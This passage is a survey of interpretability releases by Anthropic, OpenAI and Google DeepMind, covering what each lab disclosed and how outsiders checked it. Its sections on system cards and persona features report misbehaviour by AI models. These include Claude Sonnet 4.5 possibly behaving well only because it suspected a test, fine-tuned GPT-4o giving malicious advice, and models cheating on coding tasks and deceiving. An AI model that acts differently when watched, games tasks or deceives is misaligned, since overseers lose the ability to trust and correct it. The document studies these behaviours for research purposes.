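Gurnee and colleagues published the formulas, the number of prompts, the names of the models and interactive examples from Claude. They described the 1,000 prompts only as a sample from a "pretraining-like distribution". They reported results for 25 evenly spaced layers, numbered from 0 to 100 "so that layer numbers can be interpreted as percentages". Percentages make models of different sizes easier to compare, but they also conceal how many layers each model has. The layer numbers in the paper, such as 38, 54, 71, 79 and 92, come from rounding 25 evenly spaced points between 0 and 100, so readers can't use them to work out the total.

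The paper describes three zones in the network, with the word-like representations in the middle zone. Part of the evidence is a chart with visible boundaries between the zones. The paper acknowledges that skipping layers makes these boundaries look sharper than they are, and that the change is more gradual in some models. Outsiders cannot redo the chart for Claude with every layer included.

Publishing the full lens for Claude would also reveal the model's dimensions. The lens has one square matrix, J_ℓ, for each layer, so the number of matrices gives the number of layers, and the number of rows in each gives the number of activations per token.

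Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the paper and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The experts included Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of human consciousness that the paper draws on. They are well placed to judge the comparison with the brain, but that is separate from checking the measurements.

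### Running the methods on other models

On 29 May 2025, two months after the papers on Haiku, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the release of a software library that generates attribution graphs for popular open-weight models. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme led the project with Decode Research, the group behind Neuronpedia. Users can also make and explore the graphs on Neuronpedia's website without installing anything. The first examples used Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b, both much smaller than commercial chatbots.

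With the library, anyone can test the method by editing an open model and checking whether the graph predicted the result, but they cannot test the findings about Haiku. If Gemma also uses "Texas" as an intermediate step in getting from Dallas to Austin, the claim about Haiku becomes more plausible, but Haiku could still work differently.

Training new transcoders is affordable for small models but quickly becomes expensive for larger ones. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training would take about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, for Gemma 2 2B, and about 3,844 hours for Gemma 2 9B with more features and data. At $3 an hour, that would be about $630 and $11,500. They also noted that simpler transcoders, each covering a single layer, could still give useful results.

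Other organisations took up the method within months. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reported replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and the non-profit research group EleutherAI. Researchers at Google DeepMind, a direct competitor, were working on the technique in public, but this was not an independent audit because Anthropic staff took part.

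One commenter on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's forum post about the two papers, looked forward to seeing the method used in "hard auditing games", in which one team trains a hidden flaw into a model and another tries to find it. Lindsey and colleagues had studied a model with a hidden goal, but they knew the goal in advance, so their study could not show whether they would have found it using the graphs.

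The J-lens is easier to replicate than circuit tracing because it requires no training. Researchers compute one matrix per layer from the model's weights and a set of prompts, and each reading then takes a single multiplication. Neuronpedia offers readings for open models. *J-Space*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares the lens with older tools and reproduces a small example on an open model.

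The method soon changed. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether the early layers lack word-like concepts or the J-lens fails to read them. The R-lens targets those layers, and Anthropic's October version of the method builds on it. The demonstration of that version uses a Qwen model, whose dimensions are already public, so the objection to releasing Claude's lenses does not apply.

### System cards

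Anthropic also publishes interpretability results in system cards, the reports it issues with new models on their tests, risks and safeguards. These cards are meant to help readers judge whether a particular model is safe to release, while a paper explains a method and illustrates it on a model.

The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, is an early example of one that relied heavily on interpretability evidence. During safety tests, the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so it may have behaved well only because it had noticed. Anthropic's researchers looked for internal representations of that suspicion, suppressed them, and ran tests again. In some of the tests, the model then misbehaved more often. The researchers also compared SAE features from different stages of training and found that those that had strengthened included features for fake or suspicious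 content.

The card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes how the model sometimes worked out one answer to a problem in training but kept writing another, which Anthropic called "answer thrashing". In its discussion of the model's welfare, the card reports that researchers found features associated with panic and anxiety were active in these passages.

The system cards describe what the researchers did and what happened, but they have no interactive viewers for the features they name, so readers must accept the labels. The papers on Haiku include such viewers, which let readers open a feature and disagree with its label.

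Publishing the Sonnet 4.5 result gave attackers little help because they cannot edit Claude's activations, but outsiders cannot check the result for the same reason. Gurnee and colleagues later found something similar with the J-lens. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in Claude's activations during tests, and removing them could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. This finding supports the card's account, but it also comes from Anthropic and relies on the same kind of private access.

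Readers need to be more cautious about a system card in which researchers find no warning signs. Lindsey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that if their method found no problems in a model, this should only slightly reduce concern that the model was dangerous, because the method could easily have missed them. Gurnee and colleagues similarly warned that the J-lens might never show a harmful habit that training had made automatic.

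## OpenAI's 2023 release of neuron explanations

OpenAI's best-known early interpretability work studied GPT-2 XL, a model that anyone could already download. On 9 May 2023 the company published an explanation for every neuron in the model, together with the data behind the explanations. A neuron is a single unit of an MLP and produces one number for each token. Unlike an SAE feature, it is built into the network, so researchers do not have to train anything to find it.

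GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, 6,400 in each of its 48 layers. A person can work out what one neuron responds to by reading the texts that activate it, but can't do this for all of them. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to do it instead in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. In the accompanying announcement of the same title, OpenAI described the project as part of a plan to automate alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. The company expected explanations to improve as models did.

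### Explain, simulate and score

The researchers ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activations, according to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023). For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the strongest activations, as a list of tokens with the activation beside each one. GPT-4 replied with a short explanation, such as "days of the week".

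The next step tests the explanation. GPT-4 receives it with some new excerpts, but not their activations, and estimates how active the neuron would be on each token. A program then compares these simulated activations with the real ones. In the invented example below, a neuron responds to days of the week, more strongly to Tuesday than to Friday. The last two columns show what GPT-4 might predict from a precise explanation and from a vague one.

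| Token | Real activation | Simulated from "days of the week" | Simulated from "words about time" |
|---|---|---|---|
| We | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| meet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| every | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Tuesday | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| or | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Friday | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The score is the correlation between the real activations a and the simulated ones s, where ā and s̄ are the averages:

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²)

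For "days of the week", both averages are 2. The top of the fraction is 48 and the two sums below are 56 and 48, so the score is 48 / √(56 × 48), or about 0.93. For "words about time", the same steps give 36 / √(56 × 54), or about 0.65, because the simulation is wrong about "every". A perfect simulation scores 1, and one with no relation to the neuron scores about 0. Halving every prediction wouldn't change the score, since correlation doesn't depend on scale. OpenAI calculates the real score over ten excerpts, five with very strong activations and five chosen at random.

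Bills and colleagues also had a more direct test, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university course notes, call the gold standard. The researchers replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones inside GPT-2 XL and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. They then did the same with the neuron's average activation:

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with average activation)

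If the simulated activations changed the probabilities by 0.02 and the average activation changed them by 0.10, the score would be 0.8. This test takes far more computation, so the team mostly used correlation, which it found to be a reasonable substitute. It also checked that people preferred the explanations with higher scores, since GPT-4 might have been writing explanations that only GPT-4 could use.

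### The scores

OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons, well under 1% of the total, had explanations scoring at least 0.8, and that the vast majority scored poorly. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found an average score of 0.16 in a sample of 400 neurons, far below the score of the vague explanation in the example. Lee and colleagues found that most of the 1,000 best-explained neurons are in the first few layers, and OpenAI conceded that most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting".

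The team could raise the scores by asking GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and revise its explanation, by using a larger model to write the explanations, or by training the explained model with a different activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its activation. People still wrote better explanations than GPT-4. Scores fell as the explained model grew, and Atkinson and Feucht describe them as plummeting. The method therefore worked worst on the models a lab would most want to understand.

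One experiment suggested that individual neurons were the wrong unit to explain. The researchers took a random combination of neurons in layer 10, asked GPT-4 to explain it, adjusted the combination to fit the explanation better, and repeated the last two steps. The resulting combinations scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's individual neurons. Because the procedure optimised this score, it may have found combinations that are easy to describe rather than ones that GPT-2 XL uses. The result still fits the superposition hypothesis, on which SAEs also rely.

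OpenAI listed other limits in its announcement. A neuron may respond to many unrelated things, or to a concept that people have no word for, and a short explanation cannot capture either. The explanations cover what activates a neuron but not how the neuron affects the rest of the model. For example, a neuron that activates on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences. Because an explanation only describes a correlation, even one with a high score could fail on unfamiliar text.

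### What OpenAI released

A copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes open-source software, lists the released artefacts.

| Artefact | Contents |
|---|---|
| Code | Programs that generate explanations, simulate neurons and score the results |
| Neuron viewer | A website that shows each neuron's explanation and activations |
| Activations | For each neuron, the excerpts with the strongest activations, samples from several lower ranges and a random sample |
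| Explanations | GPT-4's explanations, their scores and the simulated activations |
| Connections | The neurons and tokens with the strongest links to each neuron |

In July 2023 OpenAI added explanations for GPT-2 small. In August it announced that the published activations were slightly wrong because of a bug: its software had used a faster variant of GPT-2's activation function. For GPT-2 small, the median error was 0.009, and one activation in a thousand was off by more than 0.17. Anyone with GPT-2's weights could confirm the bug and compute the correct values.

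The release disclosed nearly every part of the research but little about OpenAI's products. GPT-2's weights had been public since 2019, and the dataset revealed nothing about GPT-4, whose size and design OpenAI kept secret. OpenAI may have chosen GPT-2 XL for practical rather than commercial reasons, since a small model was cheaper to study and the method gave poor results on larger ones. OpenAI did not treat the method as a secret, and Bills and colleagues thank Anthropic's interpretability team for discussions and feedback.

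GPT-4, which generated the explanations, was available only through OpenAI's paid interface. Lee and colleagues estimated that explaining 1,000 neurons with GPT-4 cost about $200 in total for five versions of the prompt. At that rate, explaining every neuron in GPT-2 XL with one version would cost about $12,000. OpenAI's original prompt would cost more because it was the longest of the five, and simulation would add to the cost.

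Besides the cost, limited access to GPT-4 was an obstacle. A simulation uses the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible answers, which the interface did not supply for GPT-4 in 2023. Lee and colleagues had to simulate with a weaker model, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, so they could not repeat OpenAI's procedure exactly. The stored simulations allow a partial check. Chen recalculated the scores of 400 neurons from them and matched the published figure every time. That confirms the arithmetic for those neurons, but checking how GPT-4 produced the simulations would require the same version of the model.

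### Independent checks

Because both the explanations and GPT-2 XL were public, outsiders could test the explanations against the model. In September 2023, Huang, Geiger and colleagues published a Stanford-led audit, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They chose 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose explanations scored at least 0.8. For each, they had GPT-3.5 write words and phrases that fitted the explanation, put them in sentences, and checked whether the neuron was active. They also searched a large body of text for anything else that activated it.

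Only 64% of the words that fitted an explanation activated the neuron, and the explanations covered half of the words that activated it. One neuron explained as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Among these 300 neurons, explanations with higher scores from GPT-4 did not do better in the audit.

Huang and colleagues trace the problem to the small sample behind each score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains it, the chance is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the wrong explanation will almost always get a perfect score. Bills and colleagues, the original team, knew that explanations could be too broad and credit Leo Gao with noticing this first.

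The audit also tested how neurons affect the model's answers. If a neuron carries the year in the prompt "The year after 2023 is", giving it the activation it has for the year 2000 should change the answer to 2001. Huang and colleagues ran similar swaps on groups of neurons for tasks such as naming a capital city or changing a verb's tense. On most tasks, the groups they chose using GPT-4's explanations affected the answers about as much as random groups did. Groups they chose by measuring directly which words activated each neuron had much larger effects, so the model did have neurons that affected these answers.

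In an October 2026 preprint, Chen found a weakness in the score. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five most strongly activating excerpts first. A rule that predicts activity on every token in those five and on no others scored 0.227 on average, against 0.160 for GPT-4. GPT-4 did not see the order, so it could not have used this rule, and Chen devised the rule only after seeing the data. But the result shows that a simulator can score fairly well by identifying which excerpts activate a neuron, without identifying which words do.

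The explanations do contain some information. When Chen gave them to a newer commercial model, its simulations scored 0.197, but the score fell to 0.017 when Chen shuffled the explanations among the neurons.

### Transformer Debugger

In March 2024 OpenAI released a tool that addressed one of the limits it had listed, that its explanations did not cover a neuron's downstream effects. *Transformer Debugger* (2024), a forum post by Dan Mossing, Steven Bills and colleagues, introduced the tool as a way to investigate specific behaviours of small language models. A user enters a prompt and asks, for example, why the model chose one word over another. The tool identifies the neurons, attention heads and SAE features that contributed most, shows automatically generated explanations of what activates them, and traces the connections between them. The user can then switch off or change parts of the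 model and see whether its output changes.

The demonstration videos use GPT-2 small and a standard task in which the model must predict which of the people named in a sentence should come next. The release includes the viewer, software for running GPT-2 models with their SAEs, and stored examples of strong activations, and is also documented on Ecosyste.ms. The licence lets anyone reuse and modify the code. As with the 2023 dataset, OpenAI shared almost everything about a model whose weights were already public.

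Development seems to have stopped soon afterwards. As of April 2025, the code had last changed in June 2024, and the 2023 project's code in March 2024.

### Automatic explanation in 2025 and 2026

The 2023 procedure remained in use after OpenAI stopped working on it. Chen recounts that Anthropic and other groups adopted it to label SAE features, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes it as the dominant framework for automatic interpretability. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page offers a modified version of OpenAI's explainer that works with newer models such as GPT-4o.

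Researchers have largely moved from simulation to tests that need less compute. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes two. In detection, a model reads the explanation and judges whether an excerpt activates the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether one highlighted token activates the feature. The paper also proposes skipping explanations and testing directly whether the texts that activate a feature have something in common.

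These scores depend heavily on choices that should not matter. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored features in two language models while varying the texts, the random sample, the explaining model and the wording of the explanation. In the smaller model, the random sample accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, while the type of sparse autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. The average score stayed fairly stable, but the ten best features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as often as they would by chance. Rankings of GPT-2 XL's most interpretable neurons based on the 2023 dataset may be similarly unreliable, since each score there also comes from a small sample.

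Outsiders now depend less on a lab's private model for this work, and could run a similar procedure without paying OpenAI or relying on its interface. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains open-weight Gemma and Llama models to explain SAE features, although it starts from explanations that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote for Neuronpedia. When Chen used the open-weight Llama-3.1-8B to simulate the 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, it scored 0.125 against GPT-4's 0.160, a difference that could be due to chance.

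Newer methods train a model to put activations directly into words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models that answer questions about another model's activations. In Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, one model describes an activation and a second tries to rebuild it from the description, with training reducing the error. The test is similar to the one from 2023, since a description counts as good if a model can recover the activations from it.

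The approach has a similar weakness. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the descriptions were informative on three Claude models but also made false claims about the text the model was reading, and that the rate of false claims did not fall with training. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an earlier system of this kind whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but which was worse than simple classifiers at sorting the same activations into categories. A description can evidently identify an activation without reliably describing what it represents.

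## OpenAI's sparse autoencoders for GPT-4, and its later work

In the 2023 project, OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain a smaller, older model, but its next paper studied GPT-4 itself. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, by Gao and colleagues, which OpenAI published on 6 June 2024, describes a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16 million features trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. A full release would have exposed details of a product OpenAI was selling at the time.

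### Building the autoencoder

On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues compared their TopK rule, which keeps only a fixed number of the highest scores, with the older sparsity penalty. With the same number of active features, the TopK SAEs reconstructed the activations more accurately, and the difference was greater for larger SAEs.

The team also tested how much of the older SAEs' error came from the penalty shrinking their scores. They kept each SAE's active features and directions fixed and recalculated only the scores to minimize the error. The older SAEs' scores rose on average, as expected if the penalty had pushed them down. The TopK SAEs' scores showed no such bias. Correcting the scores closed only part of the gap between the two kinds of SAE, so the older ones must also have learned worse features.

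Dead features were a second problem, as in Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, and made up as much as 90% of the total in some of OpenAI's test runs. To reduce the number, OpenAI's researchers began training with each feature's scoring direction equal to its rebuilding direction. They also trained a group of dead features, typically 512, to reproduce the error left by the active features. In the GPT-4 SAE, only 7% of the features were dead. That left about 15 million working features, compared with 11.7 million in Anthropic's largest SAE, which had started with twice as many features as OpenAI's.

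The paper's scaling laws predict how the error falls as an SAE grows. For GPT-4, with n features of which k are active on each token, Gao and colleagues fitted this formula:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

Here L is the error as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average activations. With 32 active features, an SAE with 32,768 features has a predicted error of about 0.47, and one with 131,072 has about 0.42. With 128 active features, the larger SAE's predicted error falls to about 0.34.

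The second term does not contain n, so adding features cannot reduce it. With 32 active features, it is about 0.20. This surprised the researchers, because an SAE of unlimited size could in principle rebuild any activation perfectly. They suggest that some of what a model computes may be unstructured noise. If so, an SAE of this kind would give an incomplete account of GPT-4 at any size.

The researchers also trained SAEs on a series of models that shared GPT-4's design but differed in size. Larger models needed more features to reach the same error, so the SAE size that works well for GPT-2 small is a poor guide to the size needed for GPT-4. For GPT-4, an SAE with ten times as many features needed about 4.5 times as many training tokens before it stopped improving. The team did not have enough computing power to train the 16-million-feature SAE to that point.

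### Measuring the features

A low reconstruction error does not guarantee useful features, so the team proposed four other measures. One is how much worse the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. Earlier researchers had compared this damage with the effect of setting the activations to zero, and by that standard the GPT-4 SAE recovered 98.2% of the performance. But setting the activations to zero damages the model so badly that even a poor SAE scores well. Gao and colleagues instead asked how much computation it would take to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does with the reconstruction, and found that it was 10% of the computation used to train GPT-4. OpenAI used this less flattering figure in its announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024).

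As another measure, the team collected 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a text is in French or whether a person is an athlete, and looked for the single feature that best predicted each answer. On GPT-4, the results improved as the SAE trained, although it was not trained for these tasks. The features also predicted the answers better than the individual numbers in the list of activations did.

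The team tested the other two measures on GPT-2 small:

- **Explanations.** Scoring explanations with GPT-4, as in 2023, was too expensive for a test of false alarms, so the researchers described each feature by short word patterns. The patterns for TopK features caught more than 1.5 times as many of the real activations as those for the older SAEs, with slightly more false alarms.
- **Side effects.** The researchers switched off one feature at a time and measured how widely the model's next-word predictions changed. The effect spread over the equivalent of 10–14% of the possible words, compared with 60% for switching off one number in the list of activations.

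These results are stronger evidence for the method than for any particular label. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that many activations, especially in GPT-4, do not fit a single concept. OpenAI said in the announcement that it had no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid.

### What OpenAI released and what it kept

| | GPT-2 small | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained SAEs, with code for using them | a full suite | none |
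| Feature viewer | yes | yes, for 65,536 of the 16 million features |
| Layer studied | layer 8, described as three-quarters of the way through | "5/6 of the way" through |
| Activations per token | 768 | not given |

The figure of 65,536 comes from a note on the viewer that the software developer Willison (2024) quoted on the day of the release. Those 65,536 features are about 0.4% of the total. According to the note, the viewer showed examples from the Pile (uncopyrighted), a public collection, instead of OpenAI's internal training data. Willison writes that this version of the Pile leaves out two collections of books, two of subtitles and one of web text.

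The collection's name suggests that copyright was a concern, and using it also kept the training data private. As a result, visitors see how a feature responds to public texts, not to the texts from which the SAE learned it. A similar mismatch produced Anthropic's misleading bomb-making features. Visitors can still use the viewer to find features that are hard to label simply. Willison's favourite seemed to combine God's approval, telling a doctor about prescriptions, and information passed to the Admiralty.

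OpenAI gave no reason in the paper or the announcement for withholding the GPT-4 SAE, whereas Templeton and colleagues had cited safety and competition when they left out details of Claude 3 Sonnet. The paper later went through peer review for ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, but the list of releases stayed the same.

Gao and colleagues also measured computation as a fraction of that used to train GPT-4. Readers can therefore see how the error falls as computation increases, but not how much computation OpenAI used. The researchers set the number of dead features that get the extra task to about half the number of activations per token, rounded to a power of two, but they give the resulting value, 512, only for GPT-2 small. From the value for GPT-4, competitors could have estimated how many activations the model computes per token.

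The project belonged to the interpretability team within Superalignment, the OpenAI group that worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Superalignment's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the group weeks before the paper appeared. The break-up may have left fewer people to prepare a larger release, but some of the researchers stayed and led OpenAI's later interpretability work.

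### Persona features in GPT-4o

In the 2024 announcement, OpenAI said it planned to test whether features could help monitor and steer its leading models. A year later it reported such a test on GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) studied a problem that other researchers had discovered. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, can have effects far beyond the subject of the examples. After fine-tuning on code with security holes, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions.

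Wang and colleagues got the same effect by fine-tuning on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 examples for each. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank. To measure the effect, the team asked each model 44 questions and had another model judge what share of the answers were malicious.

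They then looked for the cause with an SAE:

1. They trained the SAE on the middle layer of the base version of GPT-4o. It had 2.1 million features, of which 64 were active on each token, and they trained it on 136 billion tokens.
2. They ran the 44 questions through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, and picked the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most.
3. They steered the models with these features, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations. A feature counted as a cause if adding it made the original model malicious and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less so.
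4. They read the texts that most strongly activated the ten features with the largest effects.

The strongest of the ten, which the team called the "toxic persona" feature, is active on speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Several of the others respond to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues propose that the model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice and who also behave badly in other ways.

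In this set of models, the rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. The feature also rose before the misalignment showed in the models' answers. When the team mixed bad examples with good ones, the feature became more active once 5% of the examples were bad, but the models only began to give malicious answers at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on only about 120 examples of secure code cut its malicious answers to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case.

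But the feature does not detect every kind of bad behaviour. After brief fine-tuning on ordinary answers written by people, GPT-4o sometimes gave incoherent, malicious answers while the toxic persona feature was barely active. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and compared models before and after a short round of fine-tuning. They acknowledge that searching for an unknown problem after months of training would be much harder.

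OpenAI disclosed much the same kinds of information as in 2024, with more detail about the training. The paper gives 14 settings for the SAE but describes its location only as "the middle layer". One setting, the number of dead features given the extra task, is again 512. Under the 2024 rule, GPT-4o would compute about 1,000 activations per token, not many more than GPT-2 small. That is hardly plausible for a model of its ability, so the team had probably dropped the rule, and little can be learned from the number. The researchers noted that the example texts again came from public collections.

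The paper links to a public code repository with details of the datasets. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), did not offer the SAE or the fine-tuned models for download. It instead directed researchers to open-weight models that people outside OpenAI had built and that showed the same problem.

Wang and colleagues published an embarrassing finding about one of OpenAI's own models. A version of GPT-4o without safety training, which the company kept for internal evaluations, sometimes recommended suicide to users who had asked how to handle an everyday problem. Nobody had known about this behaviour, and the researchers could have left it out without weakening their argument.

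Wang and colleagues presented the work at ICLR 2026. By then other researchers were testing the idea on models they could download. The forum post *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* accompanied one such study and its own release. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that fine-tuning several open-weight models on bad examples strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play in every model. It also weakened features for refusal and for the model's identity as an assistant. Most of the 200 features that changed most in each direction had no obvious connection to misalignment, so finding the relevant ones still took a search. These results make OpenAI's explanation more plausible, but they cannot confirm what any particular feature does in GPT-4o.

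### Weight-sparse transformers

An SAE is an attempt to untangle a model after training. In November 2025 OpenAI reported on the opposite approach, training a model that is less tangled from the start. In an ordinary transformer each neuron connects to thousands of others. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes training a model with most of its weights forced to zero, which leaves each neuron with a few dozen connections.

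To test whether this helped, the researchers gave simple tasks to sparse and ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. They removed as many parts of each model as they could while it still performed the task, then counted the connections in the circuit that remained. According to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller.

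A small circuit can be misleading if the full model performs the task in some other way. The researchers therefore also did the reverse test, removing only the circuit from the full network. The models then did much worse on the tasks, which suggests that they rely on these circuits.

OpenAI is unlikely to train its leading models this way, but "bridges" could link sparse models to ordinary ones. A bridge is a set of weights that converts one model's activations into the other's. The team trained a sparse model together with its bridges so that a mixture of layers from the two models would still predict text well. If this works at scale, researchers could study a behaviour in the sparse model and use the bridges to test the result in the ordinary one. The experiment started from an existing ordinary model, as a lab with a finished product would.

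OpenAI has been much more open with these models than with GPT-4, because other researchers can work directly on the weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes tests on OpenAI's sparse model for computer code and a few other models. A substantial share of the remaining weights could be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. This result goes beyond the circuits OpenAI had described, and nobody could have obtained it with a viewer alone.

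### The alignment research blog

In December 2025 OpenAI started a blog for shorter pieces of safety research. The first post, *Hello World*, compares it to a "lab notebook" for ideas that are too early, narrow or fast-moving for a full paper. One stated aim is to share work that would otherwise go unpublished. The blog has much the same purpose as Anthropic's Circuits Updates, which began two and a half years earlier.

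In *Announcing*, a forum post about the launch, a member of OpenAI's alignment team wrote that they had found more safety research inside the company than they expected. Much of it was too short or informal for OpenAI's main blog, and most of the company's researchers did not use LessWrong. At least some of OpenAI's earlier silence was therefore due to the lack of a suitable outlet, though one employee's impression is not enough to establish how much.

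The launch included a post that improved on the persona method. Wang and colleagues had searched among the features whose activation changed most, but a feature can change a great deal without causing anything. Their method also needed two versions of a model to compare. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, estimated instead how much each feature contributed to a particular answer:

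δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

In this formula, a is the activations, ā is their average over many texts, and d is the feature's direction. The gradient, g, measures how much the model's loss would change for a small rise in each activation. The loss is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the answer.

In an invented example, a feature's direction is (0, 0, 1), so only the third activation matters. That activation is 2.0, its average is 0.5, and the gradient of the loss with respect to it is −0.4. Returning the feature to its average would raise the loss by an estimated −0.4 × (0.5 − 2.0) = 0.6, making the answer about 45% less likely. The researchers repeat the calculation for a harmless answer to the same prompt and subtract the result, so features common to both answers largely cancel.

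Measuring the effect directly would mean running the model again for each of 2 million features. The formula needs only one set of gradients for each answer, but it is an approximation that can be badly wrong if the gradient changes between the two values of the activation.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the method on a model fine-tuned to give false health information and on one that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have. They used 35 pairs of answers for the first and 148 for the second. The same feature ranked first in both cases, although the two faults seem unrelated. It is active on angry political commentary, and they called it the "provocative" feature. Steering with it raised malicious answers by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%.

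The main text calls each model "the misaligned model" without naming it. It includes the full formula and samples of the texts behind the feature, but no download of the SAE. An outsider could therefore apply the method to an open-weight model but could not check the two percentages.

Another December post, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, also names its model. Tom Dupré la Tour returned to GPT-4o and looked at the features that had become less active after fine-tuning on bad advice. The feature whose activity fell most is strongly active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies, and on explanatory writing that resembles ChatGPT's usual tone. Restoring it brought malicious answers below 1% in every misaligned model, and left less than 1% of answers incoherent. Suppressing many of the features that helped in this way had little effect on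 the original model. Dupré la Tour concludes that these features protect against misalignment, while the toxic persona feature drives it.

An early version of these experiments had appeared in an appendix to the persona paper, and the blog post describes them at greater length. It explains the method and lists ten features with the words most closely linked to each, but it does not announce a release of the SAE. The blog is not mainly about interpretability, and OpenAI has since used it to publish a method of choosing test data for safety evaluations and an essay by Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, on keeping AI systems aligned.

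### Evidence about models before release

Wang and colleagues proposed using features to warn of misalignment while a model is still in training. Anthropic reported similar evidence in its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which described how features had changed during training. A month earlier, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 had described checking the model's written reasoning, rather than its activations, for signs of deception.

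OpenAI had explained in June 2025 why such checks might not be enough. Reading a model's written reasoning was useful at the time but might not stay so, and some models don't write out their reasoning at all. The persona experiments also gave a practical reason. GPT-4o models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks gave no malicious answers to the 44 questions, yet the toxic persona feature was more active in them, and further tests found more deception.

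OpenAI could report a result like this in a system card without revealing a model's size. The persona paper, for example, gives the rise in one feature's activation and identifies the layer only as the middle one. But the June announcement and the two December posts describe experiments on models that the researchers had made misbehave or already knew to misbehave. None of the three describes running the test on a new model before its release.

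## Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope releases

OpenAI published its GPT-4 results in June 2024 without the trained SAE. On 31 July, Google DeepMind released hundreds of trained SAEs for Gemma 2, an open-weight model family. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) explained in *Gemma Scope* that training SAEs on modern models cost too much for most researchers outside industry, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had trained theirs on proprietary models, which made it harder for others to build on the results.

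Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025. It covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion weights.

### What the team trained

The researchers trained SAEs at three places in each layer: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream. The residual stream is the running total that attention and the MLP add their results to and that later layers read from.

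| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| Layers with SAEs | all for 2B and 9B, three of 46 for 27B | all |
| Versions tuned for chat | three layers of 9B | all sizes, all layers |
| Transcoders | one set, for 2B | all sizes, all layers |
| Tools that span several layers | none | crosscoders for all sizes, cross-layer transcoders for 270M and 1B |
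| Stored activations | about 22 petabytes | about 110 petabytes |
| Weights in the trained tools | hundreds of billions | over 1 trillion |

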